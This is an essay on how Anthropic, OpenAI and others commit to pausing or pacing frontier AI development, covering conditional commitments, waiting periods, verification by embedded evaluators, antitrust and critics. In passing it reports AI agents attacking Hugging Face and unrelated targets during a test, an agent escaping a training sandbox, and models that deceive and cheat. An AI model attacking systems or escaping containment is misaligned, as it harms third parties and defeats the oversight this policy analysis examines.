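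Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so people who agree about the danger can disagree about pausing. The argument is also much stronger against a permanent withdrawal than against a short pause. A company that stops for a month can still do safety research afterwards, and its rivals may not overtake it.

Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic judges its own safety arguments also applies here. Anthropic decides whether its rivals are careless enough to justify continuing. It then needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check, though an internal one.

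### Three commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its promise to stop unilaterally with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic says the new commitments are meant to ensure it follows its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. They cover situations where Anthropic has a clear lead, its competitors have strong safety measures, or another company has a better safeguard than Anthropic does.

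The case of a clear lead comes closest to the old promise. A company that is well ahead can pause for a while without letting a less careful rival overtake it, though its lead shrinks during the pause. But to know how far ahead it is, Anthropic would have to compare its best internal model with its rivals' best internal models, which it cannot see. If it estimated its lead at three months and could be wrong by two months either way, it could be confident of only one month.

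Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not seem to think that leads are usually long enough. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, this commitment will seldom apply for long.

For the second situation, Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and the condition fails if even one relevant rival falls short. If there were five relevant developers, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Whether the condition holds therefore depends heavily on which developers Anthropic counts as relevant, and it might never hold if Anthropic included every company within a year of the frontier.

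The third situation is the easiest to recognise, because companies often publish their safeguards. If a rival showed a stronger measure was practical, Anthropic could hardly say no company could adopt it. But measures are hard to compare when companies have different weaknesses. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. An outsider would need access to both companies to check that claim.

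### OpenAI's rule and its exception

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has the firmest written rule for stopping. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it has a lead.

The halt need last only until OpenAI has "specified" what would be safe enough. OpenAI can then resume any work that meets that standard, so an engineering problem that takes a year to solve need not stop all development for a year. This is reasonable if the standard is demanding, but OpenAI sets the standard itself.

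OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, subject to the conditions described earlier. This makes its position closer to Anthropic's than it appears from the two policies. Anthropic commits to some measures regardless of what others do and adds more if its rivals are careful, while OpenAI has a strict rule that it can relax if its rivals are careless. In a race with one careless competitor, both companies could end up with weaker safeguards than they recommend.

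For self-improvement, the rule has never applied, because OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in that area. It has applied to cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI began restricting its research in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work item by item.

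When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be at Critical for cyberattacks, it promised to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, the company disclosed two broader steps:

- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring
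- an indefinite hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI's announcement also cited "rapid progress in our internal research", so acceleration was part of the reason for the pause, although no threshold for self-improvement had been crossed.

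The pause covered only one stage of training, and only for models that OpenAI meant to release. Researchers could still design experiments, study smaller models and prepare the next large run. Some Astra training also continued because it already met the new security standard. The pause lasted two weeks, or about 4% of a year, and probably delayed overall progress by less than that if work elsewhere in the company went on as normal.

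OpenAI did not set an end date for the hold on its largest run. It wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it did not publish a score or test that would count as enough. OpenAI does not seem to have announced whether that run has since started. In November it agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that a run of this kind was under way or close to starting.

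OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI paused some of its work twice within a few months while its main rivals continued, and it also cancelled one release. It still launched two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can evidently pause briefly on its own and remain competitive, but OpenAI's experience is little evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause.

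### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic slowed down later and described its steps as voluntary. On November 30, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down. He opposed a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely. This is the closest Anthropic now comes to promising a unilateral halt, but Amodei gave no test for when it would apply.

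Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

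A six-week delay reduces progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving its algorithms until January and the company can keep installing chips. The model may therefore be better when it arrives. The delay's value depends mainly on how well the company uses it. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Moving these people may slow capabilities research more than the delay itself. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

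The second measure directly addresses AI that speeds up its own development. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve later ones. Researchers can keep using the previous model during that time, so the delay to their work depends on how much faster the new one would make it. If a new model doubles the speed of research, 14 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 7 days with the new one, so the wait sets research back by 7 days.

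| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.25 times faster | Time lost if it makes research 2 times faster | Most model generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that research and training take no time, so only the wait separates one generation from the next. A new generation currently takes months, so a wait of a few days makes little difference. It would matter much more in a runaway, where AI systems might design and train their successors within days.

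A 14-day wait still allows 26 generations a year, which is an extremely loose limit. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, while Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer. Part of the 14 days may overlap with tests that Anthropic would have run anyway before wide internal use.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which could slow its research more than delaying a public release would. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company separately paused the general release of new frontier models.

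It is unclear whether Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D played any part. Constantin writes that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it met that threshold. This is a stronger claim than the wording Cotra quoted from the company's share documents, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Either way, the policy did not require a slowdown, because it calls for safeguards and reports when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic has therefore taken its clearest steps to slow its own progress outside the framework it wrote for that purpose.

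### Amodei's plan for a shared slowdown

The November steps grew out of a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated in its public Risk Report that the speed-up was less than twofold.

The other reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over much of the internet. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers can now study these behaviours. He believed an extra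 year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

The plan has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that someone can verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

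In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, a period that existing laws mostly do not cover. They would also have to accept tests and audits and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would set speed limits to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. In June, he had already called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

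People use "pacing" to mean different things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of ability. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, which introduces an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the biggest question in the debate as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's waiting period is pacing in the second sense. It limits how quickly each model can contribute to the next, but does not limit how capable a model may be.

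Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a more flexible speed limit. Each company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models under its current procedures, and commit not to go faster. A company with better monitoring could move more quickly, which gives it a reason to invest in monitoring. A fixed wait of 14 days is cruder but much easier to check, because it is the same at every company. Forethought would also make an exception if keeping the commitment meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Requiring the company that wants to speed up to prove this is better than letting it act on suspicion.

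### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in September that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

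On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

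OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and n is the number of words. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

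Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It does not saturate as a test with a maximum score does, and a company can calculate it for any model with little compute. But the companies would have to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training, and count words in the same way.

A bigger problem is that two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's most serious decision in August was to hold back a reinforcement learning run, so a limit based only on perplexity could miss the step that worried the company most. Catching it would require a second measure of what models can do as agents.

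A ceiling also doesn't limit how fast a company improves its models. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could improve them five times faster than before until it reached the limit, leaving a fifth of the time to prepare safeguards. Amodei's waiting period would slow the fastest progress but allow it to continue indefinitely. The two ideas would work better together than alone.

A slowdown that left out Google would have little chance of lasting, but Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a promise to pause or a proposal for a shared slowdown. Its framework lets it keep training a model that it is not yet willing to use for high-risk work. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had joined a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the part that AI Futures Project quotes, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical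 and governance tools needed" for pacing, so signing it did not commit anyone to slow down. The day before Amodei's and OpenAI's statements, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

### Starting, checking and ending a slowdown

| Plan | What starts it | Who would check it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical rule | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
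| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI | More evidence of alignment, with no published standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Every model that advances the frontier | Embedded evaluators could | 14 days pass |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Anthropic's judgement | Embedded evaluators could | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | A model approaches a shared limit | Not specified | The company shows that it has enough safeguards |

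The 14-day wait has the clearest start and end because it does not require anyone to decide how dangerous a model is. The other plans rely on judgement about when to start, when to stop, or both. Stopping a training run delays products and worries investors, so the company has a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards are now good enough. It would help if the company published, before the pause begins, what evidence it would need to reach that conclusion.

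Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. To check a waiting period, they would need records of which model each research agent used and for what. They would not have to read everything. Suppose a company broke the rule in 300 jobs and the evaluators inspected a random 1% of all jobs. If they recognised every violation they saw, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

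1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

Large-scale cheating would therefore be hard to hide from evaluators with complete records. It is harder to decide whether something is a violation. A new model might repair software that the training team happens to use, or do safety research that also makes models more useful, and people could disagree about whether either counts as improving future models. The compute log that Dean and Larsen proposed would at least require companies to state each job's purpose.

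Inspectors can more easily verify that a company has not started a particular training run than that its progress has slowed. A very large run leaves obvious traces because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But if the company uses those chips for hundreds of small experiments instead, inspectors could confirm the pause while the company prepares a better run. To slow progress, an agreement would also have to limit some of those experiments. Otherwise, a pause in training would mostly give the company time to work on safeguards.

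Verification between countries would be even harder, because neither side is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its laboratories. Amodei puts this step last and says that governments must take the difficulty seriously. AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. Inspectors could then learn how to check a slowdown at home before anyone relied on their methods abroad.

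### The antitrust dispute

An agreement between companies to slow down may also break the law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could be seen as doing that. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On September 18, within a week of that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

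The legal case depends on whether companies have made an agreement or separate decisions that happen to be similar. A company may normally decide alone to delay a product, even if it hopes others will follow. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait look like such decisions. A promise to slow down only if named rivals do the same would look more like an agreement. The law therefore makes it awkward for companies to make the conditional promises that their own collective-action argument supports.

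A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could come sooner than a law, though it would protect the companies less.

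### Critics who see self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown, the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader.

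The objection is stronger against some measures than others. A waiting period most holds back the company whose new models speed up research most, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models speed it up a great deal. Expensive audits favour large companies over small ones, so they could more plausibly entrench the leaders. Not all investors welcome the warnings, either. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

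Other critics think the companies' actions fall far short of their words. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mocks Altman for worrying about a pace he helps set.

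The mockery is partly unfair, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while doubting that it should do so alone. But that doubt is no excuse for being vague about the shared rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei's proposal is more specific, and he has applied a weaker version of it to his own company. Neither plan binds anyone who wants to leave, so a company under enough pressure could drop its commitment, as Anthropic dropped its first one. Only a law with penalties would change that, and Congress has not passed one.
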